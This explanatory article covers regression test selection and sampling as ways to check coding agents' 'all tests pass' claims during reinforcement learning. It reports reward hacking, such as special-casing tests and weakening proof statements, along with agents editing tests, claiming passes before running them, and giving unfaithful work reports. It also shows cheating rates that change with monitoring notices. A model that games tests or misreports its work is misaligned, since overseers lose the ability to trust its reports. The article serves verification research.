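# Regression test selection and sampling: checking test results without rerunning the whole suite

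## Test suites, reruns and their cost in reinforcement learning

Regression test selection means choosing which of a software project's tests to rerun after a code change. Programmers do it because rerunning every test after every change can take too long. Random sampling is a cruder way to save time, in which programmers run a random subset of the tests and draw a conclusion about the rest. Both methods can also be used to check coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands to carry out programming tasks. An agent usually ends its work by reporting that the tests pass. Developers train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Rerunning every test would check an agent's report, but a single training step can involve hundreds of attempts, so a partial rerun, which runs only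 some of the tests, saves time. The size of the saving depends on how much of the training time is spent on testing, which is often less than one would guess.

### Tests and regressions

A test is a small program that runs a piece of the software on a known input and compares the result with the answer its author expects. Suppose a shop's software has a function that adds 20 percent tax to a price. One test gives the function a price of 100 and checks that it returns 120. The test fails if the function returns anything else or crashes. A project's test suite (or full suite) is all of its automated tests, and normally one command runs them all and lists the failures. Suites vary widely in size. *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 480 tests in Flask, a popular tool for building websites, and 18,020 in the database library SQLAlchemy.

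A regression is working behaviour that a change has broken. If a programmer changes the rounding in a tax function to handle Japanese yen, for example, a price of 100 might now come out as 119. The old test fails and reveals the regression, even though the programmer never thought about that case. Programmers rerun old tests because they do not know what else a change has broken.

A bug may make only a few tests fail, and a partial rerun that leaves out all of them will miss it. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), researchers had a language model plant bugs in open-source projects as repair exercises for other models. The median bug made one test fail on the projects used for training and two on a separate set of projects. After reinforcement learning had taught the model to plant better bugs, the median rose to five on both.

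When the change is a bug fix, it helps to sort the tests by whether they passed before it. Suppose the tax function crashes on a price of zero. A test for that case fails on the old code and should pass on the repaired code, so it is a fail-to-pass test. The test that expects 120 already passed and should still pass, so it is a pass-to-pass test. Fail-to-pass tests show whether the agent fixed the bug, and pass-to-pass tests show whether it broke something else. Most of the possible saving lies in the pass-to-pass tests, because they can include nearly the whole suite, while a bug report usually yields only a handful of fail-to-pass tests.

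Running the full test suite can establish whether the tests pass, but not whether the program is correct. Minn and colleagues had agents hide bugs in new features and kept only the bugs that made no previously passing test fail. One of these bugs was in a SQLAlchemy cache, which stores earlier results so that the program doesn't have to compute them again. When a stored result was the special value for "nothing", the new code treated it as missing and computed it again. All 18,020 tests could run without exposing this bug.

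### How an agent earns its reward

A rollout is one complete attempt by the agent at one task. The training system first prepares an isolated environment, typically a container that holds the project and the other software it needs. The agent reads the task and issues a command, the system runs the command and returns the output, and the agent uses that output to choose its next command. In *VERLTOOL*, which describes a training framework for agents that use tools, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) report one to four such exchanges for typical mathematical problems and sometimes more than 100 for software tasks.

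At the end, the system scores the result and uses the score as the reward. In SWE-bench, a widely used set of tasks drawn from real bug reports, the agent receives a bug report and a snapshot of the project and proposes a patch, meaning a set of edits. Official scripts then apply the patch and run the tests specified for the task (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-MiniSandbox*). For their own software tasks, Jiang and colleagues set the reward to 1 if the rollout ends normally and every verification test passes, and to 0 otherwise.

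The training algorithm then uses the reward to adjust the model's parameters, making the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely and those in low-scoring rollouts less likely. Many systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout relative to others at the same task. The code isn't checked again during this update, so a reward of 1 given by mistake reinforces the agent's behaviour as much as a correct one.

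That allows reward hacking, which is earning reward by passing the check without doing the task it stands for. An agent could write a tax function that returns 120 for a price of 100 and nonsense for every other price. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, point out that rewarding passed tests can reward code that is wrong on every input the tests omit. They replaced tests with a program verifier, software that tries to prove a program correct for every input, but still had to guard against cheating. A model can weaken the statement it must prove until the proof is trivial, or instruct the verifier to assume the conclusion.

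*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* reports a result relevant to partial reruns, because it also replaces a check with one that needs less computation. The researchers wanted a model to write programming exercises of a useful difficulty, meaning that a second model would solve them in one to three of eight tries. Instead of running the second model eight times per exercise, they trained a small predictor to estimate the outcome and used its estimate as the reward. The share of useful exercises rose from about 10 to 20 percent. But the share belonging to the most common type also rose, from 32 to 74 percent, because the model kept producing one kind of exercise that the predictor scored well. A second predictor, trained to recognize such cases and then used as the only reward, did worse, with 89 percent of the resulting exercises so easy that the second model solved them on all eight tries. The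 researchers got a better balance by using the lower of the two predictors' scores.

### The cost of testing every rollout

If a training step has 512 rollouts and the project's full test suite takes 10 minutes, running the full suite on every rollout takes 5,120 minutes, or about 85 machine-hours. Running a 30-second subset instead takes about 4.3 machine-hours. Over 50 steps, the totals are roughly 4,270 machine-hours for the full suite and 210 for the subset.

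The step size is realistic. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained for 50 steps of 512 rollouts each, with eight rollouts for each of 64 tasks. Other systems use smaller steps. *ExecCritic* (2026), which trains an agent to write tests, uses 128 rollouts per step, with eight for each of 16 tasks.

Machine-hours of testing are less of a problem than they sound, though, because tests run on ordinary processors. Jiang and colleagues start each environment with one processor core, and their cluster has 512 cores across eight servers. If every run kept to a single core, the cluster could finish the 85 hours of testing in 10 minutes. The expensive hardware in reinforcement learning is the graphics processors that run and update the model, and slow testing does harm mostly because it may leave them idle.

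Zeng and colleagues timed 7,680 rollouts and found that generating one took 2,308 seconds on average, a little over 38 minutes. Scoring it took between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on which of three reward sources they used. The slowest was their own system, Dockerless, at 180 seconds, or 7.2 percent of the total. Dockerless runs no tests, but sends language-model agents to read the project's code and gather evidence about the patch, then turns the evidence into a score. The other two sources were the DeepSWE Verifier, a model that scores a patch without exploring the project, and running the tests. The faster of those two averaged 41 seconds, so running the tests took at least 41 seconds on average but less than 180.

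The system ran held-out tests, which were kept from the agent, in a container made for each project. The tasks came from SWE-rebench-V2, a large collection of programming tasks in many languages. Zeng and colleagues describe a "curated unit-test suite" for each task but do not specify how much of the project's own suite it includes. Their timing is good evidence that scoring took little time in this set-up, but a poor guide to how long full reruns would have taken.

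Yuan and colleagues found even shorter scoring times. They trained small models on artificial bugs and limited each agent to 300 seconds of interaction. In ordinary containers, the agents used 252 to 277 of those seconds on average, and computing the reward took another 15 to 16. In the researchers' own lighter environment, the reward took 10 to 11 seconds. The tasks were the same, so the five seconds saved probably have little to do with the tests themselves. A short run can include many tests. In one of their SWE-bench logs, two test files from the data-analysis library xarray, with 1,753 passing tests, finished in 36 seconds.

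Scoring therefore takes up little of a rollout when it already uses a small set of tests. Eliminating scoring time would have shortened the average rollout by at most 7 percent for Zeng and colleagues, and by about 4 percent for Yuan and colleagues with ordinary containers. Partial reruns could save much time only in projects whose full suites take far longer to run than these small sets. The savings also depend on how long environments take to set up and on occasional very slow rollouts.

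### How long full suites are

Published running times are scarce for the repositories (the stored code of software projects) that developers use in training. The closest available data covers the 15 repositories in SWE-Duel, which is a benchmark, not a training set. Minn and colleagues timed each repository's existing test suite, including compilation where the test command compiles the code. The times range from 0.7 seconds for cJSON, a small C library, to 161.8 seconds for SQLAlchemy, with a median of 10 seconds. The 10-minute suite in the worked example is long by comparison.

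The table sets several suite lengths against the generation time that Zeng and colleagues measured. The last two rows are hypothetical projects.

| Time to run the tests | Machine-hours for 512 rollouts | Relative to 2,308 seconds of generation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (median in SWE-Duel) | 1.4 | 0.4% |
| 30 seconds (the subset in the example) | 4.3 | 1.3% |
| 161.8 seconds (SQLAlchemy) | 23 | 7% |
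| 10 minutes | 85 | 26% |
| 1 hour | 512 | 156% |

For most of the SWE-Duel projects, there is no reason to run less than the full test suite. When a suite takes 10 minutes, selecting tests saves enough time to be worthwhile, and when it takes an hour, running all of it takes longer than generating the rollout. The comparison also depends on how long the agent takes. Yuan and colleagues recorded roughly 250 seconds of agent time, and a 10-minute suite would more than triple the length of such a rollout.

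Training sets probably lean towards short suites, because their makers select for them. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* excluded three projects for reasons that included "prohibitively long test suites", and recorded how long the other projects' tests took before choosing among them. *SWE-Next* (2026), a pipeline that builds training tasks from Python projects, accepts only repositories whose set-up and tests fit the time budgets of continuous integration, the automatic testing that many projects run on each proposed change. In *DeNovoSWE* (2026), a training set for writing whole repositories from scratch, the median task has 79 tests in 12 files. Programming-contest problems are a more extreme case, since the program is usually one short file. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) found that 99 percent of the original tests in one contest collection finished within about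 half a second when run on human-written solutions.

Testing takes little time in published training runs partly because of how projects were selected. Such filters remove large commercial systems with slow suites, where agents will presumably do much of their paid work. If partial reruns proved trustworthy, they might help mainly by letting those projects into training, and much less by speeding up the scoring of projects already included.

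### Set-up time and slow rollouts

Running fewer tests does not shorten the time needed to prepare an environment. In the ordinary containers that Yuan and colleagues used, preparation took about 90 seconds per rollout, nearly six times as long as computing the reward. Their lighter environments cut this to about 23 seconds. Over their training run of 12,800 rollouts (1,600 tasks with eight rollouts each), preparation came to about 320 hours with containers and 84 hours with the lighter environments. Scoring with containers came to about 56 hours. Jiang and colleagues likewise identified disk traffic during container start-up as their main bottleneck. Zeng and colleagues built a check that doesn't use tests, chiefly because testing requires someone to construct a working environment for every project first, and many projects lack one.

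Startup time matters particularly for verification, because a checker who distrusts the agent has good reason to run the tests in a fresh environment. The agent may have changed files or settings in its own. If a fresh start takes 90 seconds, cutting a 10-minute suite to 30 seconds reduces the check from 690 seconds to 120. That saves 83 percent of the total time, compared with 95 percent of the test time alone. For a 10-second suite, even a one-second subset saves only 9 percent of the total.

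*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) studies these overheads without the model's computation or the reward. The researchers work at Daytona, which sells hosted environments for agents, and hosted environments started fastest in their comparison, so the results should be read with some caution. Across four kinds of environment, the time from request to first command varied by a factor of up to 110 on light workloads. When the job included downloading a small project, applying a patch and running tests, the gap between hosted environments and cloud virtual machines shrank to a factor of about 1.9.

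They project that one extra second per rollout adds 278 worker-hours over a million rollouts. A 150-command rollout took 23.4 seconds of environment time on the fastest option and 42.5 on the slowest, a difference of 5,316 worker-hours per million rollouts. At the same rate, a 30-second test run in each rollout adds about 8,300 worker-hours per million, and a 10-minute suite adds about 167,000. The time difference between environments is therefore of the same order as the time needed to run a small test subset, and much smaller than the time needed for a long suite.

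Averages also hide the slow rollouts that delay training. Zeng and colleagues found that most rollouts took between 2,400 and 3,000 seconds, with a long tail reaching the time limit, and that the slowest rollouts determined the pace of training. Changing the reward source moved the average by less than 150 seconds and left the overall distribution almost the same. When a training step has to wait for its last rollout, testing one that finishes early can add no delay, because the tests run while other agents are still working, but 10 minutes of tests on the last rollout delay the whole step by 10 minutes.

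Some of the slowness comes from tests the agent runs itself before scoring, which a faster scoring check would not reduce. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran one test suite 22 times and another test 18 times without editing its patch in between, until it ran out of steps and failed the task.

To contain the worst cases, Jiang and colleagues allow 90 seconds for each interaction with the environment, 300 seconds for computing the reward and 20 minutes for the whole rollout. A rollout that times out receives a reward of 0, but the update ignores it. A 10-minute suite could never return a pass under such limits, so anyone who wanted to train on that project would have to raise the limit, split the suite across machines or run fewer tests.

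Time limits matter for short suites too, because a faulty patch can send a program into an endless loop. Suppose a suite normally takes 10 seconds, but one patch in 20 hangs until the 300-second limit. The average run then takes 24.5 seconds, and more than half of the testing time goes to the patches that hang. Lowering the limit to 60 seconds would reduce the average to 12.5 seconds without dropping any tests. But test times depend on how busy the machine is, so a low limit set on a quiet machine could cause correct patches to fail on a busy one. When Yuan and colleagues doubled the number of their lighter environments on one machine from 128 to 256, the average time to compute a reward rose from 8.5 to 24.2 seconds.

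## What a claimed test result says and what a partial rerun can show

An agent that ends a rollout with "all tests pass" may mean that it ran some tests, that those tests passed at the time, that the full suite passes on the code it is handing over, or that its change is correct. A reader can easily assume the strongest of these meanings when the agent has evidence only for the weakest. A rerun is good evidence of whether the suite passes on the final code, but it is much weaker evidence that the change is correct, and it can't show what the agent did earlier.

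### Four claims

"I ran these tests" is a claim about the agent's past actions, so a rerun cannot check it. If the agent never ran the tests and they happen to pass, the rerun passes too. Checking the claim requires a log of the agent's commands that the agent cannot edit. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a check of this kind, which counts the runs where an agent claims that the tests pass without having run any. An agent can also make such a claim early and correct it later. In an experiment in *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted 40 tasks. In five of them, its first command wrote both the program and a report that the tests passed, before it had run them. The tests then failed, and the model corrected all five reports before finishing, so someone who saw only the final files would have found nothing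 wrong.

"These tests passed when I ran them" also reports a result, so checking it requires the saved output of the run and the version of the code that produced it. A rerun helps only if neither the code nor the environment has changed since. Even the saved output can mislead. Ghosh's scoring program at first judged a whole command line by whether its last command succeeded, so a failing test run followed by a successful command to print a file counted as a pass. Agents make similar mistakes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that cut a code checker's output down to a line about 236 checked files and reported "All clean." That line can appear even when there are errors, and a later run found an error.

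Anyone with the code, the tests and a working environment can check the claim that the whole suite passes on the final code. A full rerun settles it, unless flaky tests or environment problems complicate the result. A partial rerun can refute the claim or make it more likely.

Test results alone can't establish that a change is correct. A failing test counts against the change only if the test is right, and a change can pass every test and still be wrong in ways the tests don't check. Researchers usually use hidden tests in place of a full specification. Dhuri (2026) did this in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, using small projects that contained a one-page file of coding rules. In 11 of 36 steps, OpenAI's Codex CLI reported that it had finished and that every test passed, but its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. The agent's own tests did pass. It had followed a rule about guarding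 against duplicate requests, which the task had not asked for, and the hidden tests checked for the behavior the task described. Rerunning the agent's tests would have confirmed its report every time. The 11 steps come from only four projects, so they illustrate the problem but don't establish how often it occurs.

Asking another model to review the change is a poor substitute for testing it. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked ten models whether finished implementations were correct, and the models were right 53 percent of the time. In the same study, agents worked through chains of 20 requests on their own earlier code. For all models but one, the most common cause of failure was breaking behaviour that the request did not touch. Rerunning existing tests may expose such failures.

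### One failure and many passes

"All 480 tests pass" is a claim about every test, so one counterexample makes it false. If a checker reruns 20 of the tests and one repeatedly fails, the claim is false regardless of the other 460. If all 20 pass, the claim becomes more likely, but a change that broke only one of the other 460 would have produced the same result. The increase in likelihood depends on how the checker chose the 20 and how many tests a typical bug breaks.

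A checker therefore needs three verdicts:

- Refuted: a test that the claim covers fails on the code that the claim is about, in an environment where the test ought to work, and the failure recurs.
- Supported: at least one test that the claim covers gave a usable result, and every usable result was a pass.
- Not checked: there is no usable result, perhaps because nobody ran the tests or because the environment broke.

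A verdict of "supported" should state how many tests were rerun. "Supported by 20 of 480 tests" leaves 460 tests unchecked, while rerunning all 480 with the claimed results establishes the claim for that environment. If the only verdicts were true and false, a checker would have to either give unexamined claims credit without evidence or penalize honest agents. Yang and colleagues similarly labelled an agent's claim unresolved when the records could not establish the state of the work, and they did not treat a missing test as enough to make a claim unfaithful.

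A refutation also gives the agent information it can use. For two models that Cuadron and Gupta studied, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of telling the agent only that verification had failed.

### Flaky tests

A flaky test can pass or fail on the same code, for example because it depends on timing or random numbers. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites earlier research in which 2 to 16 percent of test failures in large software projects were flaky. A single failure is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially in a long run. If each of 480 tests has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at random, a full rerun of correct code has a 38 percent chance of at least one failure, compared with 2 percent for a 20-test subset.

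The usual remedy is to repeat the failing test. If a checker requires three failures in a row, almost all of these false refutations disappear, as long as the failures are independent. But the checker will also miss real faults that are intermittent. If the agent's change introduces a timing bug that makes a test fail in 30 percent of runs, the test will fail three times in a row only 2.7 percent of the time. The checker can instead run that test 50 times on the old code and 50 times on the new. No failures before the change and 15 after it would show that the agent had broken something, even if the agent saw a pass and reported it honestly. If the test fails about equally often on both versions, the checker should mark it "not checked".

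Flakiness may be rare in well-prepared tasks. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran 1,929 archived evaluations of agents' patches three times each under normal conditions. Only two gave mixed results, both on the same task. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers had screened. Tests that agents write may be less stable. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), a program that inspects tests without running them flagged agents' tests as possibly flaky at an average rate of 0.435, compared with 0.301 for human-written tests. The agents handled random values and files particularly poorly.

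Outside training, occasionally rejecting correct work by mistake seems to do little damage. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions at random, the work still passed after about 98 percent of the needless repair rounds. In training, the same error would lower the reward for correct work.

### A different environment

Repeating a test doesn't help when the environment causes it to fail, because it will fail every time. Ding and colleagues found 23 evaluations whose archived verdict disagreed with all six of their reruns, three under normal conditions and three with a quarter of a processor. Nine involved tests that fetch a web address. The original runs had network access and the reruns did not, so a checker relying on the reruns would have rejected nine true claims. Another seven followed a change to the list of required tests. In the last seven, patches that had originally failed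 now passed. That disagreement disappeared on a second machine, and they could not isolate the cause.

A sensible control is to run the failing test on the code from before the agent's change, in the same new environment. If a pass-to-pass test also fails on the old code, the failure is not evidence against the agent, and the verdict should be "not checked".

This control can still miss a problem. Ding and colleagues selected 11 tasks in which the reference solution used a new version of an external library, and supplied the libraries from a store built around that solution. The reference solution passed on every task, but 6 of 15 patches that the benchmark had accepted failed in every run. All six passed once the researchers added the library versions those patches called for. The researchers picked these tasks because they expected trouble, so the figures don't measure how often the error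 happens. Before calling a failure a refutation, a checker should install the dependencies that the agent's patch declares.

### Edits after the last run

Suppose an agent runs the tests, sees them pass, tidies one more file and reports that the tests pass. The report is true of the earlier version, but the verdict for the final code is "not checked". A checker can spot this by comparing the final files with those present at the last test run. A short rerun is especially worthwhile here because no tests have been run on the final version.

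In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, then compared the final reports with the records of the work. They counted a report as unsupported only if the records contradicted it, which was the case for 6 of 42 reports on building an agent from scratch and 3 of 19 on improving one. In four of these nine reports, the agent vouched for code whose final version it had never run. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its main script produced the required output for both example cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. The script might still have worked, so a rerun could support the claim about the final code even though the agent had no basis for making it.

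The records contradicted nine reports of full completion and none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a checker with little time should use it on reports of full completion.

### Tests that the agent changed

Suppose the agent changes the expected price in a test from 120 to 119, reports the edit, and says that all tests pass. The original test fails on the final code, but the report is accurate because the agent disclosed the edit and did not claim that the original suite passes. The checker should record that the task is unfinished, but not that the agent made a false claim.

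Ghosh's pilot shows how often a checker can go wrong by ignoring the report. It ran a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, 36 times, 12 under each of three prompts, on toy Python projects whose tests contradicted each other, so no code could pass them all. A program outside the agent's control reran the original tests and logged every edit.

One prompt did not forbid editing tests. In nine of its 12 runs, the model edited the contradictory test and declared the task done. Labels based on actions alone marked all nine as false, but all nine reports disclosed the edit, though sometimes in generous terms such as "fixed a typo". In the other three runs, the model reported that it was not done. A second prompt banned such edits and told the model to say so if the tests could not all pass, and the model reported failure in all 12 runs. The third prompt dropped that instruction and, in half the runs, warned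 that an unfinished task would block a release. Of its 12 runs, four ended in "done" with a disclosure and eight in "not done". The model did not hide a failure in any of the 36 runs, although that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 percent.

### Disclosure on request

Ghosh then tested stronger models on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with deliberately faulty tests. In some problems one expected answer is wrong, and in others two tests contradict each other. No program that follows the specification can pass, so every pass is a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120. Every cheat was a special case in the program that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

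Rerunning the visible tests would not expose these cheats, because the tests do pass on the final code. Ghosh could identify them because any pass on the faulty tests was suspect, and the original, correct tests served as a hidden check.

Each attempt ended as soon as a submission passed, so there was no final report unless Ghosh asked for one. When Ghosh asked the models what they had changed, why, and what the user should know, they named the special case in all 55 cheats, including nine from runs with a monitoring notice. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 cheats, and Haiku in two of its three. Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no visible text during the task, so their silence is not quite the same as a false report. The question also encouraged candour, and the models might be less frank if a report could earn or lose them reward.

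Still, asking takes little effort and worked well here. A language model reading only the final reports identified all 55 cheats, while fixed rules applied to the files, commands and network activity found 27. Both methods flagged 5 of 202 honest runs.

One sentence in the instructions also changed how often Sonnet cheated. Ghosh compared the following versions on the same 60 problems, each of which had one wrong expected answer.

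| Sentence added to the instructions | Cheats in 60 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work and test results | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 |

On 30 problems with correct tests, Sonnet passed 28 or 29 under every version, which rules out a large loss of honest work but not a small one. In a later repeat, Sonnet cheated 24 times without a notice and 6 times with the sentence about recording. When Ghosh also offered the model a command shell and falsely described it as unrecorded, it cheated four times, but never through that shell.

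The sentence that mentioned no observer worked best, so the risk of being caught probably doesn't fully explain the effect. Ghosh measured the effect only on Sonnet and without training the model. A model rewarded during training for passing the tests might learn to ignore such a sentence.

### How reports fail in ordinary work

Impossible tasks are useful for catching cheats, but they are unlike most programming. Yang and colleagues studied real conversations between developers and agents, starting from cases that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. That category's share of all recorded problems rose between February 2025 and April 2026, even as the number of problems per user message fell. The researchers kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the error or corrected it, and they classified 339 claims into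 eleven kinds.

The last column of the table, added here to their counts, is an assessment of whether rerunning a project's existing tests could expose the error.

| Kind of error | Claims | Could a rerun expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating task success (235 claims) | | |
| Part of the required work is missing | 110 | If a test covers that part |
| The change fails under a promised condition | 71 | If a test covers that condition |
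| A narrow step or check stands in for a wider result | 56 | Seldom, since the narrow check still passes |
| Misreporting observations (45 claims) | | |
| Wrong outcome of a check | 21 | Yes, if the check was a test and the code is unchanged |
| Wrong account of past actions | 13 | No |
| Wrong quantity | 11 | Only for counts of test results |
| Misattributing evidence (28 claims) | | |
| Work or result belongs to another component | 13 | If a test covers the right component |
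| Work or result belongs to another version | 12 | Often, by testing the right version |
| Wrong source of information | 3 | No |
| Faulty technical explanations (42 claims) | | |
| Unsupported cause | 25 | No |
| Incorrect technical rule | 17 | Seldom |

Some claims belong to more than one kind, so the counts add up to more than 339. A rerun helps most directly with misreported checks and results from the wrong version, which account for 33 of the labels, or about a tenth of the claims. Many of the other errors occurred even though the reported test results were true. One agent's work passed 225 tests, but the agent uploaded it to the wrong place and reported "Done." Another agent tested a plugin's start-up with a simulated client in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that it wouldn't hang, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The proportions are probably skewed, because the collection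 includes only cases where a user noticed the error and the agent conceded it.

To estimate how common such errors are, Yang and colleagues separately examined 435 reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them, or 37 percent. The figure in AgentSWE is 9 of 61, or 15 percent, but the two are hardly comparable because Wang and colleagues required a contradiction, whereas Yang and colleagues also counted a report if even one claim went beyond the evidence.

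Reading the record of an agent's earlier commands and their output can catch some unfaithful claims that a rerun misses. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with that record. It flagged 87 percent of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 91 percent of its flags were correct.

### The tests that agents choose

An agent can report its test results accurately and still have run the wrong tests. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) examined how often five bug-repair agents ran any of the test files that SWE-bench uses to check for regressions. MASAI did so in 4 percent of cases and Agentless in 45 percent. AutoCodeRover did so in all cases because it ran every test. The work dates from 2025 and the agents used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these figures are out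 of date.

Tests that the agents wrote themselves were also unreliable. With SWE-agent, 17 to 26 percent of patches passed the agent's own test for the bug but failed the benchmark's tests. For Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, the figure was 4 to 5 percent. A checker who reruns only the tests the agent chose will miss what the agent missed, so the checker needs an independent way to choose tests.

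## Selecting tests by what a change can affect

A checker can choose tests independently of the agent by working out which test results the code change could alter. People do this unreliably by hand. Gligoric, Negara and colleagues compared developers' choices with an automated tool's in *An Empirical Evaluation and Comparison of Manual and Automated Test Selection*. The choices differed in all 450 testing sessions. In 27 percent of the sessions, the developers chose fewer tests than the tool, so they may have missed regressions.

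Some automated methods are proven, under stated conditions, to skip only tests whose results would not change. When those conditions hold, a partial rerun can establish that the full suite passes, which rerunning an arbitrary subset cannot do. But an agent can break most of the conditions, deliberately or by accident, so a checker has to enforce them.

### The selection problem

Yoo and Harman (2007), in *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, formally define the test selection problem as finding a subset T′ of a test suite T with which to test P′, a modified version of a program P. For a coding agent, P is the snapshot it received and P′ is the code it hands over. T′ depends on the change, so it is chosen separately for each patch. Minimisation instead removes redundant tests from the suite, and prioritisation only changes the order in which tests run.

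Any subset satisfies this definition, even an empty one. Rothermel and Harrold (1996), in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*, therefore proposed four criteria for judging a selection method:

- Inclusiveness is the extent to which the method selects the tests whose output the change alters.
- Precision is the extent to which it leaves out the tests whose output stays the same.
- Efficiency is its cost in computation.
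- Generality is its ability to handle realistic languages, code changes and testing situations.

Suppose a change alters the output of 5 tests in a suite of 100, and a method selects 23 tests, including 4 of those 5. Its inclusiveness is 80 percent. Its precision is also 80 percent, because it leaves out 76 of the 95 unaffected tests. In most other fields, precision would mean the share of selected tests that the change affects, which here is 4 in 23. Low precision wastes time, but low inclusiveness can also make the verdict wrong, since the missed test may be the only one that fails.

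A selection method is safe if it selects every test in T that can reveal a fault in P′. Rerunning all of T is safe but saves no work. Rothermel and Harrold point out that no procedure can identify exactly the fault-revealing tests for every program, so a useful safe method has to select some tests that reveal no fault.

A safe selection lets a checker infer the results of the tests it skips. If every test in T passed on P, and every test in a safe selection T′ passes on P′, then every test in T passes on P′. Rerunning 60 of 480 tests could then establish that all 480 pass. This inference doesn't cover tests that failed on P, because a skipped test that failed before will still fail. The checker should always add the previously failing tests to the selection, including the fail-to-pass tests of a bug fix.

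### Comparing two versions step by step

The classic safe algorithm comes from Rothermel and Harrold's *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997). It uses control-flow graphs, which are diagrams of the order in which a program can execute its statements. Each statement is a node, and an edge leads from it to each statement that can come next. A condition has two outgoing edges, one for true and one for false. The algorithm works as follows:

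1. Build the control-flow graph of P, run every test on P, and record which edges each test crosses.
2. Build the control-flow graph of P′.
3. Start at the entry points of both graphs and follow matching edges in parallel, comparing the text of the statements they lead to.
4. Where the statements match, continue past them.
5. Where they differ, select every test that crossed that edge in P, and stop following that path.

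The recording can be made before anyone changes the code. The algorithm can stop at a difference without missing any tests, because it has already selected every test that took that path.

Rothermel and Harrold demonstrate this on a procedure that averages the numbers in a file. Its three tests use an empty file, a file containing −1 (which should produce an error), and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. The new version adds a statement to the branch for negative numbers and mistakenly drops one from the branch for valid numbers.

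The two graphs match as far as the loop that reads the numbers. The path that leaves the loop also matches to the end, so the algorithm selects no tests for it. Inside the loop, the branch for negative numbers now leads to the added statement, so the algorithm selects the −1 test, the only one that took that branch. The branch for valid numbers matches for one more statement and then differs at the deletion, so the algorithm selects the test with 1, 2 and 3. It leaves out the empty-file test because that test never enters the loop.

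The safety proof starts with a test that executes a different sequence of statements on P′ than on P. Both runs follow matching edges until the sequences first differ, so the algorithm also reaches that point and selects every test that crossed the edge there, including this one. A test that it leaves out must therefore execute the same statements in the same order on both versions, so it gives the same result if nothing else has changed.

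The savings depended heavily on the program. On seven C programs of 141 to 512 lines, the method selected 55.6 percent of the tests on average and cut total time by 4 to 53 percent. Rothermel and Harrold also tried it on five real modified versions of part of an internet game with 49,316 lines of code. It selected 4.8 percent of the 1,035 tests on average and saved 82 to 93 percent of the time, or roughly five hours per version. They had to write that test suite themselves, and they had to estimate part of the analysis time because their tools could process only 85 percent of the procedures.

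A faulty version of one of the small programs shows why a safe method selects so many tests. Of 5,542 tests, 4,658 executed the changed code, but only three exposed the fault. Selecting all 4,658 guarantees that the fault is found, but cuts the number of tests by just 16 percent. A single test chosen at random from those 4,658 would have a 0.064 percent chance of exposing it. A checker that trims a safe selection to save more time gives up the guarantee and can become much less likely to find the fault.

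### The conditions of the proof

The proof depends on three assumptions, which Rothermel and Harrold set out in their 1996 paper. The old program must have finished and given the correct output on every test. Somebody must be able to identify obsolete tests, whose input is no longer valid or whose expected output is no longer correct. Apart from the code, everything that could affect the output must stay as it was when the tests ran on P. They call this requirement controlled regression testing.

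If a government raises a sales tax from 20 to 21 percent, a test that expects 120 for a price of 100 becomes obsolete and will fail on correct code. Selection cannot detect this by comparing two versions of the program, because the change is in what the program should do. New requirements usually need new tests, but Yoo and Harman observe that most work on selection assumes that the specification stays the same.

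Orso, Shi and Harrold list the requirements of controlled testing for Java programs in *Scaling Regression Testing to Large Software Systems* (2004). Each test must be able to run on its own, and must execute the same statements and produce the same output every time it runs on unchanged code. The libraries and the Java virtual machine, which runs Java programs, must stay the same. The analysis also needs information about reflection, which lets a program look up and use its own components by name while it runs.

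Repeatable execution matters because the map comes from one past run. Suppose a payment test retries its request only when a server responds slowly. If the server was fast during recording, the map does not link the test to the retry code. If an agent later breaks that code, the algorithm skips the test, even though it would fail when the server is slow. Recording each test several times and combining the maps would reduce the problem, and the checker can also rerun any test whose behaviour has varied in the past, whatever the change.

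Selection can also change the results of tests that depend on each other. Lam, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Dependent-test-aware regression testing techniques*, study tests that pass in one order and fail in another. If one test creates a file that another needs, selecting only the second makes it fail on correct code, and the checker would then refute a true claim. Running the same selection on the old code shows whether the failure comes from the patch or from the missing test. A test might also pass in the selection but fail in the full suite because of something an earlier test leaves behind. Isolating each test addresses both problems, but the checker then verifies a slightly different claim, that the tests pass in isolation.

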